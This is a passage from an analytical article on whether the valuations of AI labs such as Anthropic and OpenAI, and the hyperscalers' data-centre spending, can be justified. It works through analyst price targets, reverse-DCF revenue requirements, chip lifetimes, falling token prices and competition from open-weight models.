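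Wang's colleague Andrew Freedman, who also covers Anthropic, publicly disowned the recommendation. Freedman thinks Anthropic has a 15% to 20% chance of becoming for office work what Microsoft is for computers, a platform that other software runs on, and puts its fair value at $92 a share, or $1.68 trillion fully diluted. If the platform outcome were worth $3.7 trillion, Microsoft's market value in August, a 20% chance of it would contribute $740 billion. The other outcomes would then have to be worth nearly $1.2 trillion on average, so most of Freedman's valuation would come from outcomes in which Anthropic doesn't become such a platform.

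The highest target, $300 from Adam Shepherd at Arete Research, values Anthropic at $5.5 trillion, or 40 times the consensus revenue for 2027. In the reconstruction, Anthropic would need revenue of about $3.5 trillion in 2036 for that to be a fair price in a year's time. In July, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models the economics of AI labs, treated $6 trillion as possible in its base case. It also forecast a third-quarter profit above $1 billion, but Anthropic reported an operating loss, though its adjusted profit was about $2.5 billion.

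Needham's target is $150, Canaccord Genuity's is $135 and Wedbush's is $120. Needham expects revenue to grow by 156% in 2027, close to Goldman Sachs's forecast of 161%, so the optimists' targets again differ because they disagree about how much investors will pay for roughly the same sales.

Banks that sell an offering earn fees from it and hope for more work from the company later, so their forecasts deserve extra scepticism. Under US rules, those banks must wait at least ten days after an IPO before publishing research on it. Price targets published in the first week should therefore be free of this conflict, though any broker that wants a role in OpenAI's planned IPO has a reason to favour AI labs. Independent firms such as New Constructs and Hedgeye live by selling research, and extreme calls get them attention.

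### SpaceX and OpenAI

Damodaran valued SpaceX at about $1.3 trillion in June, just after its market value had risen to about $2.7 trillion. He valued three businesses separately. In rocket launches, he assumed that the market would grow to eight to ten times its present size in ten years and that SpaceX would hold 60% of it. In satellite internet, he assumed better technology but only part of the total market, since people in cities already have faster connections. In AI, he assumed a market of $5 trillion to $6 trillion instead of the prospectus's $26 trillion.

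After reading the prospectus, he assumed a larger role for SpaceX's AI model, Grok, in the business market. This hardly changed his valuation, because the extra sales earned thin margins and needed a great deal of capital. He also saw a contradiction in SpaceX renting data centres to Google and Anthropic while promising to beat them. He compared it to a manufacturer that plans to win the market but rents two-thirds of its factory to its two biggest competitors.

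OpenAI is harder to value because it has not published accounts. MarketWatch, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. In June PitchBook scored the quality of each lab's business and divided the lab's valuation by that score. It found that investors were paying $177.5 billion per point for OpenAI and $117.7 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic is therefore cheaper on this measure, though it may still be expensive.

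As a rough estimate from the reconstruction, OpenAI's operations would be worth about $1.25 trillion if it loses about $44 billion a year (its adjusted rate in the third quarter) until the end of 2029 and then matches the revenue and margins in the table above. So the price OpenAI is seeking is reasonable if it does about as well by 2036 as Damodaran expects Anthropic to do, with $1 trillion of revenue, about twenty times OpenAI's present run rate.

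### Can anyone forecast these cash flows?

Phalippou thinks nobody can value the AI labs by forecasting their cash flows. He defends valuation in private equity, where a buyer draws up a business plan, chooses a holding period and works out the highest price that would still earn the return it wants. Others can challenge the plan, and the buyer can later compare it with what happened. But valuing a listed company means forecasting its cash flows indefinitely. He says Anthropic might well reach the $280 billion of revenue that he thinks a $1.4 trillion price requires, but he sees no evidence that would let anyone attach meaningful probabilities to such outcomes. He puts his own valuation at under $1 billion and offers no model for it.

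That number is hard to take literally. Anthropic would be worth less than $1 billion only if its owners expected it to use up nearly all of its $249 billion in cash and short-term investments and get nothing in return. That could happen if demand collapsed and Anthropic still owed the cloud companies $276 billion in minimum payments, but this is an extreme forecast, and the person making it also says that forecasts are impossible.

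Phalippou's objection is stronger than the number. The professional estimates in this section run from $144 billion to $5.5 trillion, a 38-fold range, which is what one would expect if nobody knew the answer. His objection applies fully to forecasts of revenue and margins in the 2030s, which account for most of the disagreement.

When people say that he makes a lot of assumptions, Damodaran replies, "What choice do you have?" Someone who pays $126 for a share is betting on some set of future cash flows, or on a later buyer who will make that bet. Refusing to forecast is sensible for an investor who can stay out, but it doesn't help someone who already owns the shares and has to decide whether to keep them.

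A wide range can still be informative. Damodaran replaces his main inputs with ranges, which gives him a spread of values for the company. He uses it to remind himself how wrong he could be. In the reconstruction, the 4 December price corresponds to the highest of his three revenue forecasts. A reader can be very unsure where revenue will end up between $200 billion and $1.5 trillion and still think that a price that only revenue at the top of the range would justify is too high.

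Some of the uncertainty will also go away by early 2028, when Anthropic's 2027 revenue will be known. Cape Fear Advisors estimated the yearly return to someone who buys Anthropic at $2 trillion and holds it for ten years, if revenue grows after 2027 at the pace of Alphabet's best decade. If 2027 revenue is about $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than the 5% or so on a Treasury bond. If it is about $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9%. At a price of $2.3 trillion, the returns are about 1.4 points lower. The consensus forecast for 2027 is roughly halfway between the two revenue figures.

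### The valuations on one share count

This table converts the estimates to the fully diluted count of 18.28 billion shares.

| Source | Value ($tn) | Per share | Compared with $126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Constructs, low scenario | 0.14 | $8 | −94% |
| Hedgeye (Wang), target | 1.08 | $59 | −53% |
| New Constructs, middle scenario | 1.10 | $60 | −52% |
| Damodaran | 1.48 | $81 | −36% |
| Hedgeye (Freedman), fair value | 1.68 | $92 | −27% |
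| Wedbush, target | 2.19 | $120 | −5% |
| **Market price, 4 December** | **2.30** | **$126** | |
| Average of 18 targets | 2.40 | $131 | +4% |
| Canaccord Genuity, target | 2.47 | $135 | +7% |
| Needham, target | 2.74 | $150 | +19% |
| Arete, target | 5.48 | $300 | +138% |

Damodaran and New Constructs made their estimates before the IPO. If those estimates leave out the money the IPO raised, including the sale to partners, each is about $6 a share too low. Adding $6 would still leave them all well below $126.

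All the cash-flow valuations are below the market price, and every estimate above it is a price target. A target is a forecast of next year's price, so it has to be discounted for a fair comparison. At 10%, the average target is worth $119 today and Canaccord's about $123, which leaves only Needham's and Arete's above the market price. Cash-flow valuations from two firms are a small sample, and the same method once made Tesla look overvalued at a price that later proved cheap. But the sceptics have published the revenue and margins they assume for 2035 or 2036, while the optimists' targets are mostly a multiple of 2027 revenue.

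Two valuations of a company can rank differently in total than per share if they use different share counts. Before the listing, the forecasting firm FutureSearch gave a median estimate of $1.16 trillion for Anthropic's market value 90 days after the IPO, well below Damodaran's $1.48 trillion. But FutureSearch counted only outstanding shares, so its estimate is higher per share, at about $87 compared with Damodaran's $81.

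## How much revenue would justify today's prices and data-centre spending?

A reverse DCF works back from a company's price to the revenue that would make it fair, whereas the valuations so far worked from a forecast to a price. It still requires guesses about the required return, the profit margin and the date by which growth will have slowed. But whether a company could ever sell that much is easier to argue about than what Anthropic's revenue will be in 2036.

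### Working back from a share price

Anthropic's market value on 4 December was $2.30 trillion. If investors who buy at that price want 10% a year and the company pays out nothing for ten years, it has to be worth $5.97 trillion at the end of 2036. Suppose it has matured by then and sells for 12 times its yearly profit, the multiple that the earlier formula gave for a company growing by 4% a year and paying out 70% of its profit. It would need a yearly profit of $497 billion, which at a net margin of 25% requires revenue of about $2 trillion. Anthropic's revenue this year will be around $52 billion, so revenue would have to grow by 44% a year for ten years.

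Applying the same steps to the $1.68 trillion valuation that newspapers report gives about $1.45 trillion of revenue. This is too low because the valuation counts only the outstanding shares.

The shortcut can also overstate the revenue needed. The year-by-year reconstruction of Damodaran's valuation needed only $1.5 trillion of revenue in 2036 to support the same price. Most of the difference comes from cash. Anthropic already holds more than $200 billion, and the cash it would earn on that path through 2036 is worth about another $440 billion today. Together these cover almost 30% of the price, so less of it depends on cash flows after 2036. The shortcut therefore overstates the revenue needed by a company that is rich in cash, and understates it for one that will have to sell new shares to cover its losses.

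### What Anthropic's price requires

In August 2026, when Anthropic's rumoured price was $2 trillion, Damodaran worked backwards to the revenue that would justify it. Assuming an after-tax operating margin of 30% and a cost of capital of 10%, he found that Anthropic would need revenue of close to $1.2 trillion if the AI market matures in ten years, and close to $2 trillion if it takes fifteen. Each extra year raises the required revenue by a tenth because the value that buyers need compounds at the cost of capital.

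He repeated the exercise for all companies that sell AI products and services, assuming a combined price of $5 trillion, which he thought was probably too low, and a 20% margin. To justify that price, they would need yearly revenue of $5 trillion after ten years, or more than $8 trillion after fifteen. When he valued SpaceX in June, he had assumed an AI market of $5 trillion to $6 trillion. By his own figures, the sector's price in August required nearly all of that market to develop on schedule.

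A quicker calculation in Fortune (2026) gives a much milder answer. At the average Nasdaq-100 company's earnings multiples, a $2 trillion Anthropic would need a yearly profit of $59 billion to $79 billion today. If the profit takes five years to arrive and buyers want a return of 10% a year, it would need to be $95 billion to $127 billion.

The best-known estimate comes from *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (2026), by Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Ryan Cummings of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. They conclude that Anthropic would need annual revenue of $519 billion by 2031 to justify a $2 trillion valuation. Their calculation assumes a 10% annual return for investors, a forward P/E of 21.3 in 2031 (the ratio for US technology companies), and an operating margin of 30%, which leaves 23.7% after tax at 21%.

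These inputs give revenue of $638 billion, not $519 billion. Growing $2 trillion by 10% a year for five years gives $3.22 trillion. Dividing by 21.3 gives a profit of $151 billion, and dividing that by 23.7% gives the revenue. One possible explanation is that they started from a price of about $1.63 trillion, which would produce $519 billion and lies within the $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion they expected for the IPO. Another is that they forgot the tax, because dividing the profit by the 30% margin gives $504 billion. The second explanation fits better with their remark that revenue of $251 billion would be half of what the valuation implies. Either way, the published figure is about a fifth too low for the $2 trillion price in their title.

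They point out that the number is more than 14 times Google's inflation-adjusted revenue five years after its IPO, which makes the target sound harder to reach than it is. Google had revenue of only about $3 billion in 2004, the year it went public, and multiplied it by about seven in the next five years. Anthropic starts from $52 billion and would have to multiply it by ten to reach $519 billion, or by twelve to reach $638 billion. That is still harder than what Google did, since growth usually gets more difficult with size, but it is nowhere near 14 times as hard.

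The next table puts the calculations on the current price of $2.30 trillion, with a required return of 10% throughout.

| Inputs | Years to maturity | Value as a multiple of profit | Net margin | Revenue needed | Growth a year from $52bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and Cummings | 5 | 21.3 | 23.7% | $0.73tn | 70% |
| Damodaran, ten-year wait | 10 | about 14 | 30% | $1.4tn | 39% |
| Worked example above | 10 | 12 | 25% | $2.0tn | 44% |
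| Damodaran, fifteen-year wait | 15 | about 14 | 30% | $2.3tn | 29% |

The five-year version looks easiest in dollars only because it assumes that someone will pay 21 times profit in 2031, and that buyer will be counting on growth after 2031. New Constructs' claim that a $2 trillion price needs twice Nvidia's profit, which Dina reports, is also a reverse DCF, but it assumes a much thinner margin.

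Bernstein and Cummings attribute the high revenue requirement largely to Anthropic's compute commitments, but their method has no input for commitments, which can affect the result only through the margin. Their 30% margin is fairly generous, since the median for large US technology companies is 23.9%. At the median, the required revenue rises from $638 billion to about $800 billion.

In the reconstruction of Damodaran's forecast, Anthropic's revenue reaches $635 billion in 2032, only a year later than the $638 billion target that has been called "fantastical". He valued the company at $1.48 trillion rather than $2 trillion mainly because he expected a thinner margin. The revenue target alone doesn't show that the $2 trillion price was absurd, but it does show that buyers were already paying for a very good outcome.

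### What the hyperscalers are spending and borrowing

The labs' customers also have to support a larger investment, the data centres. In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee in June, West (2026) put the first-quarter capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $130.65 billion, 71% more than a year earlier. The four expected to spend about $700 billion for the year. By July they were on track for more than $725 billion, according to the campaigning website Counterfire (2026). Reaching that total would require almost $200 billion in each of the remaining three quarters.

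Spending plans have outrun the forecasts. Bank of America's *Exploring real revenue in AI* projected that the major hyperscalers' spending would grow from $154 billion in 2023 to over $600 billion in 2027, a level they are passing a year early. Bernstein and Cummings add Oracle and SpaceX to the four hyperscalers and use industry forecasts of $5.7 trillion for 2026 to 2030. If the six firms spend about $800 billion this year, they would have to average more than $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030 to reach that total. Peck's *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (2026) reports a higher estimate, presented at the Brookings Institution in September, of $10.3 trillion of infrastructure through 2032. That is 3.6% of US output a year, more than the country spent on its railways, highways or electric grid at comparable stages.

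Big technology companies used to pay for data centres out of their profits. West cites a Morgan Stanley projection that they will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash. Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative this summer. *This Obviously is an AI Bubble. The Math Says So*, from the investment newsletter Anomaly Investments, reports that Amazon's did too, because its capital spending over twelve months reached $151 billion, more than its operations generated in cash. The venture investor Tunguz notes that Alphabet has sold a bond that matures in 2126, the first hundred-year bond from a technology company since Motorola's in 1997.

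Leases add to the debt. A company usually records a lease on its balance sheet only when the lease begins, so a signed lease on an unfinished data centre is easy to miss. Anomaly Investments puts such commitments at $662 billion. Oracle has $248 billion of data-centre leases that run for 15 to 19 years, but its customers' contracts often run for only five (Fortune, 2026). Oracle is therefore relying on demand for the buildings at a decent rent in the 2030s and 2040s.

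Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, calls this a "looming math problem" because the same revenue can't keep paying for both infrastructure and shareholders' returns (Pringle 2026, *AI investors face a 'looming math problem,' warns top economist*). A company can close the gap with debt for some years, but lenders are paid before shareholders, so a given shortfall in revenue then costs shareholders more.

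### How much revenue a data centre needs

Suppose a company spends $100 on AI chips that last five years. It wants a 10% annual return, and power, staff and other running costs take 40% of revenue. To recover the $100 and earn that return, the company needs $26.40 a year after running costs, so customers have to pay it $44 a year. That adds up to $220 over the chips' life, or $2.20 for each dollar invested. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

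| Change | Revenue needed a year per $100 of chips |
|---|---|
| None | $44 |
| Chips last three years | $67 |
| Chips last six years | $38 |
| Required return of 5% | $38 |
| Required return of 15% | $50 |
| Running costs take 60% of revenue | $66 |
| 25% tax on profit | $48 |

The life of the chips and the running costs affect the revenue needed far more than tax or a few points of required return. Tunguz made a similar estimate for $431 billion of spending. With a gross margin of 60% and 5% interest, that spending would require $180 billion of revenue a year if the chips last five years and $276 billion if they last three.

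Nobody knows how long these chips will be worth running. Most companies spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. SiliconANGLE (2025) expects the hyperscalers to converge on five, and notes that specialist AI clouds already use shorter periods. The choice affects when the cost appears in the accounts, but not cash flow. Spreading $100 over six years gives an annual charge of $16.70, compared with $20 over five. If the chips wear out or become obsolete sooner than the accounts assume, reported profits will be overstated during the boom and understated later. Anomaly Investments puts the understated depreciation at $176 billion for 2026 to 2028. That is about $59 billion a year, a noticeable but bearable amount for a group in which Alphabet and Microsoft alone earn about $266 billion.

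AI chips may have short useful lives because Nvidia aims to release a new generation every year, and an old chip that still works may not earn enough to cover its electricity. But Anthropic paid much more than its usual rates for $5.0 billion of short-notice compute last quarter, so in 2026, at least, working chips of any age could find a customer. If the compute shortage ends, the argument for short lives will get stronger, probably suddenly, because everyone's spare capacity would come onto the market together.

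### The published estimates

In *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time* (2026), Bernstein and Cummings estimate that the six firms they study have spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and taken in $277 billion of AI revenue. They then calculate the revenue needed to pay back the spending under two standards. The lower one requires the investment to earn just its cost of capital, and the higher one requires it to match the firms' return on their existing businesses. The money already spent would require $2.4 trillion to $3.8 trillion in revenue over the next six years. Including the spending forecast through 2030 raises the requirement to between $13.1 trillion and $18.7 trillion over ten years.

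The lower figure is $2.30 of revenue per dollar of spending, close to the $2.20 in the simple example, so the result doesn't depend on anything unusual in their model. The lower figure also roughly equals these firms' total revenue from all their businesses over the past ten years.

Callum Williams of The Economist argued in July that AI revenue was growing fast but not fast enough. He later compared several independent estimates of the revenue needed and found them close together. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) summarises his comparison as showing that companies need $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year of additional AI revenue by 2030, five to six times what they make now.

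Other estimates are further apart.

| Estimate | Spending | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $5tn up to 2030 | $0.65tn a year |
| Bain, 2025 | $0.5tn a year by 2030 | $2tn a year by 2030 |
| Bernstein and Cummings, 2026 | $5.7tn, 2026–2030 | $13.1–18.7tn over ten years |
| Williams's comparison, 2026 | several forecasts | $2.4–3.0tn a year by 2030 |
| Bain, 2026 | up to $1.5tn a year by 2031 | $6tn a year by 2031 |
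| Gartner, 2026 | data centres through 2030 | $8.5tn in total through 2030 |

JPMorgan's figure of $650 billion a year, reported in The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom*, is the outlier. It is 13% of the $5 trillion investment. If most of that money goes into chips that last five years, replacing them would take more than $650 billion a year, before anyone earns a return. The figure makes sense for buildings and power lines that last decades, but it is probably too low for what the hyperscalers are buying.

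Bain, a consulting firm, tripled its estimate of the revenue the AI industry needs in a year. In 2025 it expected capital spending of about $500 billion a year by 2030, which would require about $2 trillion of revenue. Bloomberg's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026) reports that Bain now expects the industry to need $6 trillion, with spending of as much as $1.5 trillion a year. The required revenue is four times the yearly spending in both cases, so Bain apparently expects three times as many data centres rather than worse economics for each one.

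Gartner, a technology research firm, expects no more than $3.6 trillion of the $8.5 trillion in revenue to arrive through 2030, a shortfall of nearly $5 trillion, according to *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026). The cut-off date explains part of the shortfall. A data centre that opens in 2029 has most of its useful life after 2030, and a fair test would include the revenue from those years.

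### Why the estimates may ask for too much, or too little

Bernstein and Cummings's higher standard is too strict a test of whether the spending makes sense. The usual rule, which the brokerage LPL (2026) sets out in its analysis of the cloud business, is that an investment adds value whenever it earns more than the cost of capital. A company with a very profitable search business should therefore still build a data centre that earns less than search does, as long as the return exceeds the cost of capital. The higher figure is relevant to judging a share price based on the assumption that the new business will be as profitable as the old one. The lower figure, $13.1 trillion, is the right one for judging the spending itself.

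Their estimate also assumes that the cost of capital doesn't rise much, though Peck points out that interest rates have been rising. In the simple example, moving the required return from 10% to 15% raises the revenue needed by 13%, which suggests that even a large change in rates would not greatly alter the estimate.

Revenue also leaves out some of what the companies gain from their spending. If Meta uses its own chips to show better advertisements, or Microsoft uses them to write code with fewer engineers, the gain doesn't count as AI revenue. A dollar saved on costs adds a full dollar to profit, while a dollar of AI revenue adds only 60 cents after running costs in the example above. Bain's 2025 estimate included savings that companies might make with AI and then spend on more computing, and it still found a gap of $800 billion a year. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University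 paper, is more doubtful and describes extra revenue from adding AI to existing products as possible but far from certain. Nobody outside the companies can measure these gains well, and the companies have a strong incentive to overstate them.

The phrase "five to six times what they make now" is questionable because it implies current AI revenue of about $500 billion a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, cites an estimate of just under $200 billion for the whole generative AI market. On that estimate, the industry needs twelve to fifteen times its current revenue. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* (Dubach) compares four widely cited figures for 2025, which range from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion. They cover different things, from US companies' spending on generative AI to all worldwide spending on anything related to AI.

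Some of the larger totals also count the same money twice. When a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Google $48 of it for compute, the two companies together report $148 of revenue, but customers have spent only $100. Google's $48 is the right number for judging its investment this year, but that revenue lasts only as long as Anthropic's customers keep paying. Bernstein and Cummings note that the requirement rises further without revenue from labs that the hyperscalers partly own.

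The strongest objection to the large numbers is that companies have not yet spent most of the $5.7 trillion. If revenue disappoints in 2027, the hyperscalers can cancel projects for 2029, which lowers the revenue they need. The $13 trillion would justify the current plans, and a shortfall would mostly lead companies to scale them back. The money they cannot get back is the $1.2 trillion already spent, plus any binding leases and orders. Losing $1 trillion of it would be a disaster for almost any industry, but that is about 12% of the August market value of Alphabet and Microsoft alone. A cut would hurt the chip suppliers more, because their sales come from the hyperscalers' spending.

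A cut in data-centre spending would also have mixed effects on the labs. Anthropic's compute contracts come to about $117 billion a year in the late 2020s, 4% to 5% of the $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion in revenue needed in 2030. The data centres could therefore lose money even if Anthropic met every forecast in Damodaran's valuation. An overbuilt industry would rent out spare compute cheaply, which would help a lab to the extent that it hasn't already locked in today's prices. But the hyperscalers are also the labs' shareholders and lenders, and may be less willing to fund them if they fear losses.

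### Has any large company grown this fast?

To justify its current price, Anthropic would need to increase its revenue by 39% to 44% a year for ten years, or 70% a year for five. Amazon was almost exactly Anthropic's current size in 2011, with revenue of $48 billion, and grew 26% a year to reach $470 billion ten years later, one of the best records of any large company. At that rate, Anthropic would have revenue of a little over $500 billion in 2036. With Damodaran's margin and the cash from the IPO, the reconstruction would value it at about $0.94 trillion, around 40% of its current price.

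Companies have grown faster from this size. Nvidia's revenue went from $27 billion to $130 billion in the two years to January 2025. Growing by the same multiple would take Anthropic to about $250 billion in 2028, well above the $190 billion to $200 billion that Wang says it has projected. But there is no good precedent for growing around 40% a year for a decade from a base of $50 billion.

Technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year, according to You and Bye. OpenAI and Anthropic have so far been exceptions. Their combined revenue run rate tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. Harvard Business School professor David Yoffie said of Anthropic that "no company in history has grown so big, so fast" (quoted in Landymore (2026), *Economists Are Hyperventilating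 Over the AI Bubble*).

This growth can't last. You and Bye calculate that revenue tripling every year would reach the size of the world economy in about six years. The question is how quickly growth will slow, and it has already started to. OpenAI's run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November. If Anthropic meets Goldman Sachs's forecast for 2026, its fourth-quarter revenue will be equivalent to about $75 billion a year. Their combined run rate would then have risen from about $105 billion to $125 billion in four months, a pace of roughly 70% a year. Some of the slowdown may come from a shortage of compute, and some comes from customers reacting to their bills. Landymore describes companies that have set tighter spending limits or moved part of their work to cheaper Chinese models.

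The five-year calculation requires revenue to grow 70% a year until 2031. Industry revenue would have to grow 86% to 97% a year to rise from $200 billion to between $2.4 trillion and $3.0 trillion in four years, or 48% to 57% a year from a base of $500 billion. To justify the infrastructure spending, the whole market would therefore have to grow roughly as fast as the two leading labs have grown since August, for four more years.

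Given the history of earlier technologies, Bernstein and Cummings doubt that AI profits will arrive soon enough to justify the spending. In 1900 electricity supplied 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and it took about 30 more years to reach 80%, because owners first had to work out how to rearrange the factory floor. Railway tracks and power lines lasted long enough for demand to catch up, but chips last only five or six years. Cummings told Peck that the industry will probably earn trillions of dollars in profit eventually, but not as soon as the investments require.

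### Forecasts that proved too low

Forecasts of AI revenue have mostly been too low, which is a problem for the sceptics. In August 2025 Citi's *AI* (2025) forecast that AI revenue would grow from $43 billion that year to $780 billion in 2030. A constant growth rate would put revenue at about $77 billion in 2026 and $245 billion in 2028. By August 2026 the market was already approaching an annual run rate of $200 billion. A run rate is not a full year's revenue, and the definitions may differ, but the forecast looks more than a year behind.

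The Economist's article on adoption said demand looked "surprisingly flimsy" about three years into the boom, because surveys showed that large companies were using AI less. The two main labs' revenue then more than tripled in eight months. On 5 October, Bernstein and Cummings pointed out that Anthropic had lost $1.76 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, more than double Uber's loss per dollar in 2016. But Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about four cents per dollar, as its prospectus showed weeks later.

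Earlier forecasts were too low, but the next one may not be. Revenue beat expectations partly because AI agents for writing software became good enough to pay for around the end of 2025. You and Bye compare this with the jump after ChatGPT's launch, when revenue rose more than tenfold in a year before growth slowed to threefold. They expect growth to depend on whether further jumps follow, for example in other office work. Judge (2026), who studies finance at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that revenue large enough to service trillions of dollars of debt would imply an unprecedented disruption of jobs, because customers would be paying for AI largely out of the wages they save.

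Forecasts of spending were too low as well, so the revenue needed to justify it has risen. As Bernstein and Cummings say, the gap between spending and AI revenue is wider in dollars than a year ago. But the ratio of spending to revenue has fallen, because the four largest spenders raised their capital spending by 71% in the year to the first quarter while the labs' revenue more than tripled. If revenue keeps growing faster than spending, the gap will close by itself, though this will take a few years in which growth does not slow too much.

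Revenue over the next year will be better evidence than any of these models. Bernstein and Cummings calculate that the six hyperscalers need between $520 billion and $850 billion of AI revenue in the coming year, three to four and a half times their estimate for this year. In a milder test, You and Bye think that if the two main labs' combined run rate passes $300 billion by August 2027, AI will eventually be a trillion-dollar industry even if the models stop improving. Analysts expect Anthropic's revenue to be about $136 billion in 2027. If that is right, OpenAI would have to triple its present run rate by that August for the two to reach $300 billion.

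## Will competition leave the AI labs with large profits?

A lab can reach the revenue that its share price assumes and still disappoint its shareholders if competition keeps its profit margin low. In the reconstruction of Damodaran's valuation of Anthropic, revenue reaches $1 trillion in 2036 with an operating margin of 27.5%. The table shows the valuation at different final margins, with the cash from the IPO and the sale to partners added. The last column gives the approximate 2036 revenue needed to justify the 4 December price of $126.

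| Final operating margin | Value with $1tn of revenue | Per share | Revenue needed at $126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.61tn | $33 | $5.6tn |
| 25% | $1.47tn | $81 | $1.7tn |
| 40% | $2.34tn | $128 | $1.0tn |

With $1 trillion of revenue, Anthropic would need a margin of about 39% to justify a price of $126, compared with a median of 23.9% for large US technology companies today. At a 10% margin, it would need about as much revenue as Damodaran assumed for the entire AI market when he valued SpaceX.

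### What protects a margin

A seller that charges far more than its costs attracts rivals, who undercut it until the extra profit is gone. Sellers that keep high margins for decades usually have some protection. The simplest is a product that stays better than anyone else's. Their customers may also find it expensive to leave, or they may spread a fixed cost, such as training a model, over more sales than a small rival can. A shortage of compute also helps, because a rival without it can't serve the customers it would win by cutting prices.

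The labs have limited control over compute and research talent. Chipmakers and cloud companies can take much of the gain from a compute shortage, as with Anthropic's $5.0 billion bill for short-notice compute. Some of these suppliers are also rivals. Bernstein and Cummings point out that Google can pay for its own lab largely out of advertising profits, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no such business. Skilled researchers have bargaining power too. According to Damodaran's slides *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* (2026), Alphabet lost 5.4% of its market value, more than $100 billion, when its chief AI scientist, Jeff Dean, left to found a start-up.

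Damodaran expects the AI market to split in two. In basic products, the company with the lowest costs should win and prices should fall. In expensive products for difficult work, technical skill should matter more, and a product built around a customer's own data should be harder to replace. Anthropic's valuation assumes that it stays mostly in the second market and that this market is large.

### How fast prices are falling

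Labs bill by the token, a fragment of a word that a model reads or writes. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) puts the median list price at about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 and under $0.50 in early 2026. But prices of flagship, mid-range and economy models changed very differently, so the median is a poor guide to what the best model costs.

The price of a fixed level of capability matters more for profits. Epoch AI found that the lowest price for reaching a given benchmark score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. Studies of the whole range of models on sale find slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, matched 21,024 list prices with benchmark results and estimates that the price per token of equal capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range of 10% to 59%. The study's price index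 didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate a decline of 71% a year from early 2024 to October 2026.

In both of the slower estimates, almost all of the decline comes from new models that offer more capability at a similar price. Older models mostly keep their list prices and lose their customers. Zhang and colleagues measured this loss on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. A frontier model's share of revenue there halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96% in a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share.

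This leaves a lab little time to recover its training costs. In a market that isn't growing, a model whose sales halve every twelve weeks brings in about 17 weeks' worth of peak sales over its life. If the model cost $5 billion to train and the lab keeps 85% of revenue after serving costs, sales would have to peak at a rate of almost $18 billion a year to pay for the training.

Market growth has softened the effect so far. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale after a year was earning almost as much as at the start. At the roughly 40% yearly growth that Anthropic's price requires, most of that benefit would disappear. However, OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, and the data exclude large companies with negotiated contracts, which are Anthropic's main customers.

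The labs have also started to cut some list prices. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI lowered the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%, and that Anthropic announced cuts in August. Falling prices hurt margins only if costs fall more slowly, and Anthropic's costs per dollar of revenue have fallen a great deal over the past year.

### How closely open-weight models follow

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Any cloud company can then run the model and sell access to it, which pushes the price towards the cost of the compute. A lab that keeps its weights private can charge a premium only for what the open models can't yet do.

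For each open-weight release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score on an independent index. The gap was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for China's DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. It was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, in November 2026, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo in December. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026.

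Public benchmarks probably make open models look better than they are, because developers can train on the questions or tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. The private gap is the better guide to what a customer would notice, but even ten months is a short lead for an asset that costs billions.

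The price gap between open and closed models is smaller than one might expect. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. On an independent index, Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi scored 55. Moonshot evidently wants to make money too, although other companies can undercut it now that the weights are public.

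Customers can save much more by adapting an open model to their own work. Tunguz reports a test by Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. After extra training on legal tasks, an older Kimi model fully passed 15 of 100 tasks at a cost of $84, while Anthropic's Opus passed 14 at a cost of $954. The scores are effectively tied, and Harvey designed the test itself. Both models also failed most of the tasks, and a law firm might pay eleven times as much for a model that passed fifty. Cursor, which sells coding tools, built its own production model on an open one. A large buyer that can do this has a strong bargaining position with a lab that earns most of its money from coding.

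Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open models to take a growing share of repetitive, automated work, and closed labs to pull ahead where they can train directly on feedback from their users. If that is right, open models will limit the size of the closed labs' market more than they limit profit margins on the work those labs keep.

### Do customers stay?

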